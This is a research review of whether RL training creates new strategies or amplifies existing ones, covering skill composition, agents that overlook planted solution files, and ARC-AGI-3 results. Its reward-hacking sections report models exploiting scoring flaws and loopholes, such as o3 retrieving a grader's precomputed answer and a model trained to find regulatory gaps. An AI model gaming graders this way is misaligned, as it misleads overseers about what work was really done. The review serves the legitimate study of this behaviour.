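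|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forwards | 10.7% | 11.0% | 97.1% | 99.3% |
| Backwards | 38.9% | 96.0% | 11.9% | 11.6% |
| Both | 27.1% | 94.1% | 64.3% | 97.1% |

The copies that knew both methods learned to match the method to the problem. The others got better at the method they knew but still performed close to chance on the problems it didn't suit. They never invented the other method, although it would have earned far more reward. Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new strategies emerge in any of their experiments.

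A model can also have a usable strategy but sample it too rarely for training to reinforce it. *The Model Knows Another Way* (2026) reports that, for Qwen2.5 models of up to 7 billion parameters, some exploration failures come from which strategy the model samples rather than from a lack of ability. Steering some rollouts towards strategies the model could already use let training reach similar rewards in markedly fewer steps.

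### Building solutions that the base model hardly ever produces

The strongest replies to Yue and colleagues concern solutions that combine skills the model already has. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) first taught a model to predict what individual functions do to a string of text. They then used reinforcement learning to teach it to apply one function to the output of another, which it had not learned to do before. The skill extended to chains of more than two functions and to a different task whose basic operations the model already knew. Training the model to predict the next word of the same data produced none of these abilities.

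Krishnamurthy and colleagues got a different result when they chained their arithmetic problems together. If the model had already learned from examples with two linked problems, reinforcement learning extended its ability to solve them to chains of three to five. Without those examples, reinforcement learning produced no improvement, although the model could solve each problem on its own.

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, offers a way to reconcile the two by distinguishing whether a model can carry out each part of a solution from whether it samples a complete one within a practical number of attempts. In tests on three small language models, some had mastered every part but learned nothing from reinforcement learning, because no complete solution turned up during training. A modest amount of teaching on how to combine the parts was enough to produce a few successes, and reinforcement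 learning then brought large gains.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that making a model more reliable at familiar steps can also let it solve longer problems. A solution with 20 steps that each succeed half the time is as hard to find as the combination to the 20-move lock. If practice on shorter problems raises each step's success rate to 90 per cent, the whole solution succeeds in about 12 per cent of attempts. The model can then solve a problem that it could not solve in practice before, even though it could already do every step.

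Experiments on larger models and other tasks also show skill at combining parts carrying over:

- *Composition-RL* (2026) tested models on chains of three problems. Including chains of two in the training raised accuracy from 40 to 69 per cent for a model with 4 billion parameters, and from 58 to 78 per cent for one with 30 billion.
- Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Trained models could solve problems with arrangements of operations that they had not seen in training, though they learned shallow, balanced arrangements before deep, lopsided ones.

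### Watching a shortcut form

Researchers cannot easily tell whether a strategy is new to a model that has read much of the internet. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, avoided this problem by training a model from scratch on an artificial language. Its rules replace short strings with single letters. For example, "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a", so "bae" can become "bc" and then "a". The model learned these single steps from long worked sequences. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward it for reducing a long string to the correct final letter.

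On harder problems, the ordinary solution was too long for the model's output limit, so the model needed shortcuts, such as going from "bae" to "a" in one step. On the two hardest levels, the base model solved none of the 32 problems in 1,024 attempts at each. After training, it reliably solved problems at these levels within 16 attempts. Valid shortcuts began to spread after about 5,000 training iterations and were more common than single steps by about 12,500. The model also increasingly reused shortcuts it had already found.

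The reward checked only the format and the final letter, so an invalid step could still earn full reward if the answer came out right. Abdulsalam and colleagues compared GRPO with a method that simply imitates successful attempts, which picked up many invalid steps. In a group of G attempts with n successes, GRPO changes the probability of a feature roughly in proportion to

k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n)

where k⁺ is the number of successes that contain the feature and k⁻ the number of failures that do. If an invalid step appears in one of four successes and three of four failures, the result is 1/4 − 3/4, so GRPO makes the step less likely. Imitation copies it from the one success and ignores the failures.

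The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can assemble steps the model never saw as single moves. The base model may still have given them some probability, since 1,024 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.3 per cent. In a similar test on simplifying logic circuits, the trained Qwen3-4B found solutions within 16 attempts that the starting model rarely found in 1,024. According to the same paper, *ProRL* (2025) had argued that prolonged training could let a model solve problems that remained unsolved under extensive sampling.

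*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) looked for new abilities inside a network and identified 13 internal features that showed no measurable link to reasoning early in training but a clear one by the end. The paper suggests that training built these features from scratch, but they may have been there early on without the network using them.

Yue and colleagues were right that much of the improvement in existing models comes from making known solutions more likely. But the later experiments contradict any general rule that training can't go beyond what the base model samples in practice. They show that training can build new combinations from familiar parts, but provide much less evidence that it can supply a missing part.

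### When researchers supply the loopholes

Reward hacks can come from the base model's repertoire in the same way. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied what happens after a model learns to reward hack. They gave a pretrained model knowledge of particular hacks, either by training it on synthetic documents that described them or through prompts. They then trained it in Anthropic production programming environments that were vulnerable to these hacks, and it learned to use them.

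Supplying the knowledge makes sense for that purpose, but it means we can't learn from the experiment whether the model would have discovered the hacks itself. In a hypothetical example, if reading about a hack raises its probability from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20 per rollout, the hack will appear in 96 per cent of batches of 64 rollouts from the start, instead of in fewer than 1 per cent, so training only has to select a strategy that someone else has described.

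### Seventy-two simulated rule systems

In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) built SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated rule systems. Thirty-two are based on real regulations, from which the researchers removed later amendments that closed known loopholes. Twenty contain planted loopholes, and another 20 retell those in invented worlds. The researchers did not give their model any of these loopholes.

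The model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, reads the rules and the scoring system and writes a plan to get a high score. The prompt contains no instruction to look for loopholes. A second model, Gemini 3 Flash, converts the plan into actions, works out their consequences from fixed rules and scores the result. Whenever a plan exploits a loophole, the program adds a rule against it to the next prompt, so the model has to look for another.

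Liu and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with three methods that used the same number of rollouts but left the model's weights unchanged. They measured each method's recall, the share of the removed amendments or planted loopholes that its plans matched.

| Method | Real regulations | Planted loopholes | Planted, in invented worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent samples from one prompt | 53.75% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
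| Repeated prompting, with new rules added | 42.81% | 46.46% | 50.92% |
| Evolutionary search using the model | 53.44% | 52.39% | 59.49% |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25% | 51.95% | 52.10% |

On the real regulations, the first strategy that reinforcement learning discovered in each system covered 44 per cent of the amendments on average, the first five covered 57 per cent and the first ten 61 per cent. In a simulation of social-media engagement, reinforcement learning scored about 25 times as high as repeated prompting.

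Reinforcement learning helped, but sampling the model without it found almost nine-tenths as many of the real loopholes. The model could also have read about these loopholes, which were publicly documented. Evolutionary search did slightly better than reinforcement learning on the planted loopholes. In the invented worlds, both evolutionary search and independent sampling did clearly better than reinforcement learning.

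After training, four other open models found 46 to 52 per cent of the real loopholes. The untrained Qwen3-30B-A3B found more through independent sampling, so the choice of base model can matter as much as the training.

Liu and colleagues present a drug-patent simulation as evidence of novelty. The model first found loopholes that US law had closed in 2003 and 2013, in that order, and then some that Congress had only considered closing. But people had already debated those later loopholes in public, so the model may have recalled them too.

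Better evidence that training taught something general comes from a model that the researchers trained only on the real regulations and tested on the planted loopholes. Its best checkpoint scored more than 15 percentage points higher than models trained on the planted sets themselves, and above every method in the table. Choosing the best checkpoint inflates this result, but memorising particular airline or patent rules would not have helped much in an invented world. The model therefore seems to have become more inclined to look for gaps in rules.

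In five longer runs, the model kept finding loopholes through all 100 iterations, although its scores usually peaked early. The best airline-ticket plan came at iteration 0, presumably before any training. Liu and colleagues report these long runs only for reinforcement learning, so we can't tell how many of the later loopholes the untrained model would have found if sampled for as long.

More random sampling also seemed to help. In three of the real systems, which had about 30 amendments between them, average recall was 57 per cent at a low sampling temperature, 70 per cent at the normal setting and 80 per cent at a high one. The differences amount to only a few amendments, but we would expect them if the base model's proposal distribution included some loopholes at low probability.

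### How often models hack, by task

The rate of reward hacking varies widely between tasks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 reward-hacked in about 30 per cent of runs on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering tasks. On HCAST, a larger and more varied set of software tasks, the rate was below 1 per cent. METR suggested that the difference might be because models could see the full scoring code in RE-Bench but often had only a description of the scoring in other tasks.

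A model that can read the scoring code may be able to work out a loophole without having seen it before or searching at length. In one of METR's examples, o3 was asked to make a program run faster. Instead, it searched the running software for the correct answer, which the grader had already calculated, and returned that. Programming manuals explain how to inspect running software, but the hidden answer was specific to this task, so the model probably combined a technique it had read about with a flaw it had found.

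These rates don't show how much of the behaviour reinforcement learning added. Models that have had extensive reinforcement learning to improve their reasoning tend to exploit loopholes more often than other models, but the training could produce that difference by making known tricks more likely, by making the model better at finding new ones, or both.

### Telling recall from discovery

The model seems to have mostly recalled the loopholes in SocioHack's real regulations, since people had written about them and the model often proposed them before reinforcement learning. MacDiarmid and colleagues' model used hacks that researchers had described to it. The hacks most likely to be discoveries depend on details that no one could have written about beforehand, such as where the answer was in METR's grader.

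The planted loopholes are harder to classify. With independent sampling, the untrained model found more of them in the invented worlds than in the realistic versions, so it didn't need a familiar setting. But Liu and colleagues based the loopholes on patterns from published research, so the model may have recognised a pattern without knowing the particular case.

To test whether training only amplified a loophole, researchers can give the base model the same prompts and as many rollouts as the training used. The wording of the prompts matters because a refusal could easily be mistaken for ignorance. SocioHack's model often refused when asked directly for loopholes but hardly ever when asked for a high score. If the whole loophole never appears, researchers can apply Qu's distinction and test whether the model can carry out each part separately.

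To measure how much a language model's hacking depends on its training text, researchers could train one copy of the model on documents about a hack and another on the same amount of unrelated text, then give both the same reinforcement learning in an environment where the hack works. If the second copy also learned the hack, they could count how many more rollouts it needed than the first.

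## Language-model agents that see an easier way and do not take it

A language model may know a strategy and be able to carry it out, yet pass it by when the chance comes up. This can happen in three ways. The agent may never encounter the easier way, for example because it doesn't list the folder that holds a useful file. It may encounter it without recognising its use, as when it sees the file's name and carries on. Or it may recognise the use and still not act, because it prefers its own plan, thinks the shortcut would be wrong or forgets about it. The chance that it takes the easier way is therefore a product:

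P(use) = P(encounter) × P(recognise, given an encounter) × P(act, given recognition)

If each factor is 80 per cent, the agent takes the easier way only 51 per cent of the time.

### Answers left in plain sight

In experiments from 2026, researchers put a complete solution to each task in the agent's environment. They used three benchmarks. In Terminal-Bench, the agent carries out tasks by typing commands on a Linux computer. In SWE-Bench Verified, it fixes bugs in real software projects. In AppWorld, it runs everyday errands through simulated apps for things like messaging and payments.

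For the first two benchmarks, the solution was a file in the agent's working folder, usually named solution.sh. For AppWorld, it was an extra command in the list of apps, documented as returning the complete solution to the task. The researchers counted a solution as discovered once it appeared in the agent's terminal output, even if only as a name in a list, and as used if the agent then interacted with it.

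The table gives results for two openly available models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and GLM-4.7. The last two columns show how often they completed the tasks.

| Benchmark | Model | Discovered the solution | Used it | Success with no solution present | Success with one present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | gpt-oss-120b | 81.2% | 37.1% | 44.5% | 55.9% |
| Terminal-Bench | GLM-4.7 | 78.6% | 49.9% | 44.6% | 62.0% |
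| SWE-Bench | gpt-oss-120b | 98.2% | 17.4% | 45.9% | 46.9% |
| SWE-Bench | GLM-4.7 | 53.4% | 5.9% | 63.1% | 63.5% |
| AppWorld | gpt-oss-120b | 97.5% | 0.5% | 40.5% | 43.1% |
| AppWorld | GLM-4.7 | 100% | 0.3% | 63.3% | 62.3% |

On AppWorld, every model saw the command that would give it a finished answer in over 90 per cent of runs on average, but each used it in less than 7 per cent. Having the command available made almost no difference to how many tasks the agents completed.

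The researchers conclude that agents ignore the solutions they discover in most runs. This holds on two of the three benchmarks, but the Terminal-Bench results are less extreme. If the discovery and use rates are both percentages of all runs, gpt-oss-120b used 46 per cent of the solutions it discovered there and GLM-4.7 used 63 per cent.

Whether the agents used the solution also depended on the task. Over ten attempts, gpt-oss-120b used it at least once on 82.5 per cent of the Terminal-Bench tasks. If it had been equally likely to use the solution on every task, it would have done so at least once in ten independent attempts on about 99 per cent of them.

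### Prompts, effort, tools and training

With a basic prompt, gpt-oss-120b used the Terminal-Bench solution in 23 per cent of runs. Telling it to explore the environment first raised this to 29 per cent. The 37 per cent in the table comes from a prompt that also told it to investigate every file it discovered before starting the task. Even with that instruction, the agent often left the solution file alone. The same prompt also gave the best single-attempt results on the ordinary benchmark, where 44.5 per cent of runs succeeded, compared with 40 per cent under the basic prompt.

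More reasoning helped gpt-oss-120b both discover solutions and use them. When its reasoning effort went from low to high on Terminal-Bench, its discovery rate rose from 63 to 81 per cent, and the share of discovered solutions that it used rose from about 18 to 46 per cent. On AppWorld, it never used the solution at low or medium effort. Changing the randomness of its output made almost no difference.

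Adding a tool had the opposite effect. The researchers ran gpt-oss-120b on SWE-Bench in two agent programs, with and without a dedicated file-editing tool. With the tool, use of the solution fell from 17.4 to 11.3 per cent in one program and from 16.0 to 8.4 per cent in the other. Perhaps a specialised tool encourages a fixed routine of finding, editing and testing code.

The researchers argue that agents also do best on the ordinary benchmarks in the set-ups where they pay most attention to unexpected information. The results for prompts support this better than the results for tools. In the second program, gpt-oss-120b fixed 50.8 per cent of the ordinary SWE-Bench bugs with the editor and only 5.8 per cent without it, so a good routine helped far more than being alert to shortcuts.

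To study training, the researchers fine-tuned copies of a Cohere model to imitate successful attempts by gpt-oss-120b. One copy learned from a broad range of command-line tasks and another only from AppWorld tasks. On AppWorld with solutions present, the narrow copy succeeded on 44 per cent of single attempts, compared with 35 per cent for the broad copy. Given ten attempts, the broad copy completed slightly more tasks and used the solution at least once on 41.5 per cent of tasks, compared with under 30 per cent for the narrow copy. This resembles the crossovers in mathematics, where training made a model more reliable and less varied.

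Training on the right kind of task also helped somewhat. A copy trained on software repairs used 21.5 per cent of the SWE-Bench solutions, compared with 14.8 per cent for the broad copy, though the repair copy was trained only once.

The researchers kept only the shortest successful attempt at each task as a training example, which could have taught the copies not to look around. But the broad copy used the Terminal-Bench solution in 50 per cent of runs, more than the model it imitated. The researchers also tried three ways of training agents to respond to unexpected information, such as removing files partway through an attempt and putting them back. None increased the use of solutions.

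### Blindness or restraint

An agent may leave a ready-made answer alone because using it would be cheating. The solution file is an obvious alternative if the user would be happy for the agent to use it, but a loophole if the user wants the agent to do the work. The prompts partly supported the second reading. They told the agent to complete the task by itself without asking the user for help, and the SWE-Bench prompt listed steps for reproducing the fault and repairing the source code.

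The researchers examined the agents' reasoning mainly to find out whether the agents suspected a trap. They had GLM-4.7 read what the agent wrote and did in the three turns after each discovery, then sort every unused solution into one of five categories. They checked 50 of the classifications by hand and found that the evidence was correct in all of them.

No category covered agents that thought the shortcut would be cheating. The closest were suspicion of a trap, which accounted for none of the unused solutions, and a stated preference for solving the task independently, which accounted for at most 4.9 per cent of them. Combining these classifications with the discovery rates gives a rough breakdown of all the runs by gpt-oss-120b.

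| What the agent did | Terminal-Bench | SWE-Bench | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never discovered the solution | 19% | 2% | 3% |
| Discovered it but never mentioned it | 22% | 78% | 76% |
| Mentioned it but made no plan to look into it | 20% | 1% | 20% |
| Chose its own approach, or planned to look and didn't | 2% | 2% | Under 1% |
| Used it | 37% | 17% | Under 1% |

In most of the misses, therefore, the agent seems not to have recognised that the solution would be useful. In one AppWorld run, it copied out the list of apps, including "solution", and went straight on to the commands for the phone. But a model doesn't necessarily write down every reason for what it does. If training has taught it to avoid answer keys, it may skip one out of habit, and its written reasoning would look the same as if it had noticed nothing.

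Changing the file's name gives better evidence against restraint. An agent that hasn't opened a file called README.md can't know that it contains the answer, so it can't be avoiding the file on principle. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used the solution in 37.5 per cent of runs when the file was called README.md and 37.1 per cent when it was called solution.sh, so restraint probably explains little on that benchmark.

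The SWE-Bench result is harder to interpret. Agents used the file in 7 per cent of runs when its name described it as the solution to this specific task and included an instruction to read it first, compared with 8.4 per cent when it had the plain name. An agent that read the long name would easily have recognised what the file was for, so the agents either paid little attention to the list of files or understood and chose not to use the solution.

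On Terminal-Bench, the researchers also sent the agent a message when it first came across the solution, asking whether anything it had observed could be relevant to the task. This raised its use of the solution from 37 to 53 per cent. Telling the agent to find and run the file raised use to 95 per cent and success to 82 per cent, so it was able to follow a solution. But both messages came from the user and could have sounded like permission, so an agent that was holding back might have responded in the same way as one that had not noticed the solution.

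To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to vary attention and permission independently. In half the runs, they could require the agent to describe every file and command before it starts. Within each half, the user would tell some agents that they may use anything in the environment and tell an equal number that they must work out their own answer. If the agent hasn't noticed the easier solution, describing the files and commands should make it use that solution more often, even when permission stays the same. If the agent has noticed the solution but is choosing not to use it, permission should increase use and description alone should not.

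A further test would replace the answer with something equally useful that nobody would call cheating, such as a colleague's script for the same job. An agent that held back only to avoid cheating would have no reason to ignore the script.

### Why other agents go looking for the answer

Two differences may explain why o3 hacked rewards in METR's reports, for example by searching for the grader's answer, while the agents here did not take the easier way. First, o3 was carrying out a plan to find that answer, whereas the agents here had to notice something they were not looking for. An agent that is good at carrying out such a plan can still be bad at noticing things outside it. Second, o3 could see the scoring code, whereas the prompts in the solution experiments offered no score to raise.

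Task wording can clearly make a large difference. It raised gpt-oss-120b's use of the same file from 23 to 95 per cent, while the three fine-tuned copies ranged only from 41 to 50 per cent on Terminal-Bench. Training could still explain o3's behaviour, because all the copies learned by imitation. Reinforcement learning against a score might teach a model to look for the grader, whereas imitating short, tidy solutions would not. A fair comparison would give one model the same tasks before and after such training, with the scoring code visible in some and hidden in others.

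### Blocks that only need turning

Agents sometimes miss an easier way that nobody could object to, and restraint can't explain those misses. *AI Agents that Generate Knowledge Must Learn via Interaction* (Ghugare, Narasimhan and Eysenbach, 2026) describes several in BuilderBench, a set of more than 50 tasks in which an agent controls a simulated robot arm to build structures from cubes. The researchers looked closely at an agent based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which had three attempts at each task and wrote itself notes on what it had learned.

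One task was to balance two cubes side by side on top of a third, making a T. The cubes are 4 centimetres wide, so the centre of each upper cube has to be 2 centimetres from the centre of the lower one. This places each upper cube's centre exactly above the lower cube's edge, and the first upper cube tends to slide off. If the lower cube is turned by 45 degrees, its corners reach 2.8 centimetres from its centre and support both upper cubes. The agent correctly noted that the overlap was marginal, but for the last attempt it planned to place the cubes more carefully and in a different order.

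In another task, the agent had to keep two cubes in mid-air, one above the other. The solution was to stack them and hold them up together. The agent instead guessed that there was an invisible base, although its cubes had already dropped to the ground where the base should have been. It later gave up that idea and used one cube to support the other, but this could put only one of them in the right place.

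The robot could turn a cube and hold one in the air, so the agent had the necessary actions but not the idea of using them this way. Ghugare and colleagues think the main problem is that the agent always tries whatever it expects to solve the task immediately, and hardly ever does something just to see what happens. They chose these cases to illustrate failure, though, and the same kind of agent solved many easier tasks, some with as many as nine cubes. It also worked from lists of coordinates, whereas a person would look at the blocks.

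### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests this kind of discovery on a larger scale. It is a set of 135 small puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, which builds tests of how well AI systems handle unfamiliar problems. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal by playing. People without special training have solved every game.

The scoring compares the number of actions an AI takes with a human baseline. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that if the baseline player finished a level in h actions and the AI took a actions, the AI scores (h/a)² for that level, up to 1. An AI that takes ten times as many actions as the baseline player scores 1 per cent. The baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players, so an ordinary person would not score 100 per cent. OpenAI's *How enabling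 two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on the public games.

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.37 per cent, or about 0.5 per cent by ARC Prize's revised figures a month later. Later models did no better. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 replays and what the models wrote as they played to find out why. Coding agents compared each run with a written strategy for the game, and a person checked the findings.

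In the most common failure, the agent noticed what an action did but didn't work out what it was for. In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 had learned by its fourth step that one button rotated a container, and by its sixth that another poured or dipped paint, but it never combined the two to copy the pattern shown on the screen.

The models also mistook the games for ones they knew, such as Tetris or Frogger. GPT-5.5 treated a game about matching keys as Breakout and tested moves that made sense only in Breakout. What language models learn from human writing makes stairs an obvious thing to try in NetHack, but here it led them to try the wrong things.

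Winning a level could make a model's later play worse. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of another game in 37 actions while believing that a click teleported its character, because the level could be won despite this mistake. On the second level, where it had to push shapes into matching places, it kept clicking on the targets and never recovered. In the same game, GPT-5.5 correctly identified the two targets and the second character it could switch to, but never committed to a plan based on them. That is closer to recognising an option without acting on it, although we know GPT-5.5's thinking only from a separate test mode in which it was asked to explain itself more.

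### How much was forgetting

Part of the failure came from the harness, the program that connects a model to the game. OpenAI found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the reasoning behind them, so it could appear blind to what it had already discovered. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old material raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

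OpenAI had an interest in showing that its model was better than its official score indicated, but ARC Prize's co-founder François Chollet accepted the main point. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he considers general settings available to all users fair and objects only to harnesses built with knowledge of the benchmark.

Scores then rose quickly. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026 the model reached 62.7 per cent on the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9 per cent on one that also preserves its hidden reasoning. Its score on the standard harness ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent depending on the reasoning setting. It scored at least 96.7 per cent on every setting when its reasoning was preserved, so most of the shortfall on the standard harness came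 from lost context. It also took fewer actions than the median successful person on 96 per cent of levels.

In a further test, Astra could write and run its own code. In a maze game, it first wrote a route-finder, then added programs to handle combat and moving patrols as it met them. It used another program to compare its predictions with what it saw. The agents in the solution experiments lacked this habit of checking observations against the plan.

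### What late-2026 systems still miss

The newest scores on the standard harness, from a news report (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*), are 81.2 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 70.3 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100 per cent when its reasoning was preserved. Smaller and cheaper models are far behind. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.82 per cent and Meta's Muse Spark Open at 0.42 per cent, both from October 2026. An agent that runs on small models like these is still likely to overlook things that a person would soon work out.

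It is also uncertain how far the gains carry over to other unfamiliar problems. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 in July, almost four times the previous record. But The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports a much smaller improvement on Witness, a private set of puzzle games. When one game combined rules in a less familiar way, Opus 5 did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the ARC-AGI-3 format was public, so it could have trained the model on similar puzzles, though there is no evidence that it used the actual games.

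The models in the solution experiments were well behind the frontier by late 2026. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra that November, as IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* puts Fable 5.2 at the top of a widely used index of model ability. Such models might well use far more of the solutions. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't show whether they would, because a player with no instructions has to pay attention to everything, while an agent repairing software already has a plan that usually works and needs some reason to consider anything else. Rerunning the experiments with current models, and varying the file's purpose and the user's permission separately, would measure this directly.
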